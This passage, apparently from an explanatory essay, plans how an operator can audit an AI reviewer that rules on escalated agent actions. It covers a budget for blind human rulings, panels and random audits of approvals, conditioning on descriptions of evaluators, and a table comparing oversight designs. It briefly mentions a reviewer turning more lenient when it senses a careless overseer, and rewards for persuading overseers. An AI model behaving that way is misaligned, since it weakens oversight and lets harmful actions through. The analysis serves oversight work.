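In their other experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted responses. Correct labels raised its even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%, still below the 82.0% that the original model scored before any of this training.

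Nobody has applied the method to rulings on escalated cases, but an operator could attach a description to each ruling, such as "one programmer, saw only the command, decided in four seconds" or "panel of three, full transcript, ruled blind". The operator would then always give the deployed reviewer a description of a fully informed panel. The model would need enough careful rulings to learn the difference, and the obvious alternative is to train only on those.

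Harris and colleagues discuss two objections that apply here. The descriptions may be inaccurate, and the model may not behave as though an unrealistically good evaluator exists. A reviewer trained this way might also become more lenient whenever its input suggested that a careless person was in charge, since errors in the arithmetic test rose when the label described a more suggestible evaluator. Because three of nine runs failed, the operator should test each trained version on fresh panel rulings before using it.

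### A plan for 500 escalations and 300 extra reviews

Suppose the operator in the invented example can afford 300 reviews a month beyond the 500 escalations. One reasonable plan is to have people rule blind on all 500 and then divide the work like this:

| Use | Cases | Extra reviews |
|---|---:|---:|
| Escalated cases kept for audit | 250 | 0 |
| Escalated cases that go to a panel, to fit a two-parameter curve | 100 | 120 |
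| Escalated cases grouped to draft written rules | 150 | 0 |
| Random sample of the reviewer's approvals | 150 | 150 |
| Random sample of the reviewer's denials | 20 | 20 |
| Second looks at sampled approvals that the first person would deny | Up to 10 | 10 |
| Total | 500 escalated, 170 others | 300 |

The operator draws the 250, the 100 and the 150 at random. The panel needs 100 second rulings and about 20 third ones. With the careful person's error rates, wrong labels among the 100 fall from 12 to about 4, and the expected share of denials falls from 24% to about 20%, which is the true rate of harm. One month of panel rulings still leaves a margin of error of about 8 points either way, twice the error of about 4 points that the panel removes. Pooling about six months of rulings reduces the margin to about 3 points, so the operator should do this before changing any scores. The panel also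 shows how often the first person errs, so the operator can correct the denial rate in the audit half.

The approvals get the largest share because checking them is the plan's only way to look for harm that the reviewer misses. In a year, people would check 1,800 approvals, of which about 8 would be harmful. After each month's sample is used to test the current version of the reviewer, it can be added to the weighted training data for a later version.

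A second model could grade the remaining approvals to make the estimate more precise. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate together with the second model's own error rates, and uses the human-labelled cases to rule out implausible values for those errors. Grouping cases by the model's confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to roughly 30% compared with the strongest alternative, but the method introduces some bias. It would probably help little in the first months of this plan, because harm is rare in the sample. If people found one harmful approval and the second model had flagged it too, the method would narrow the estimate of that model's detection rate only to between about 35% and 94%.

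If one missed harm counts the same as 100 reviews, as assumed earlier, the 300 reviews are equivalent to three missed harms. The plan therefore breaks even if it eventually prevents three of the 60 harmful requests that go ahead each month. For a coding agent with only a handful of escalations, nearly all the extra reviews would need to go to randomly chosen approvals instead.

The plan combines several designs because no single design addresses every failure. The entries for Evaluation-Conditioned Training are guesses, since using it on rulings is only a proposal.

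| Design | Wrong rulings | Approval prediction | Selection bias | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | No | No | No | Reveals it among escalated cases |
| Threshold or two-parameter curve | Opposite errors cancel out | Limited, because the order of requests stays the same | No | Easy to refit, but can't learn new kinds of request |
| Blind rulings | Only those copied from the reviewer | Removes the reward for persuasion | No | Stops recommendations from shaping later labels |
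| Panel | Yes, if members are usually right and err independently | Only if the panel has better evidence | No | No |
| Later outcomes | Yes, where harm comes to light | Yes, where harm comes to light | Covers approvals but not denials | Yes, after a delay |
| Expert consistency | Only where experts disagree and outcomes exist | No, where experts share a mistake | Partly | No |
| Written rules | Isolated ones | Partly, if the approver checks the reasons | No | Yes, if someone keeps revising them |
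| Weighted random audits | No, and weights magnify them | No | Yes | Yes, but slowly |
| Evaluation-Conditioned Training | Possibly | Possibly | No | No |
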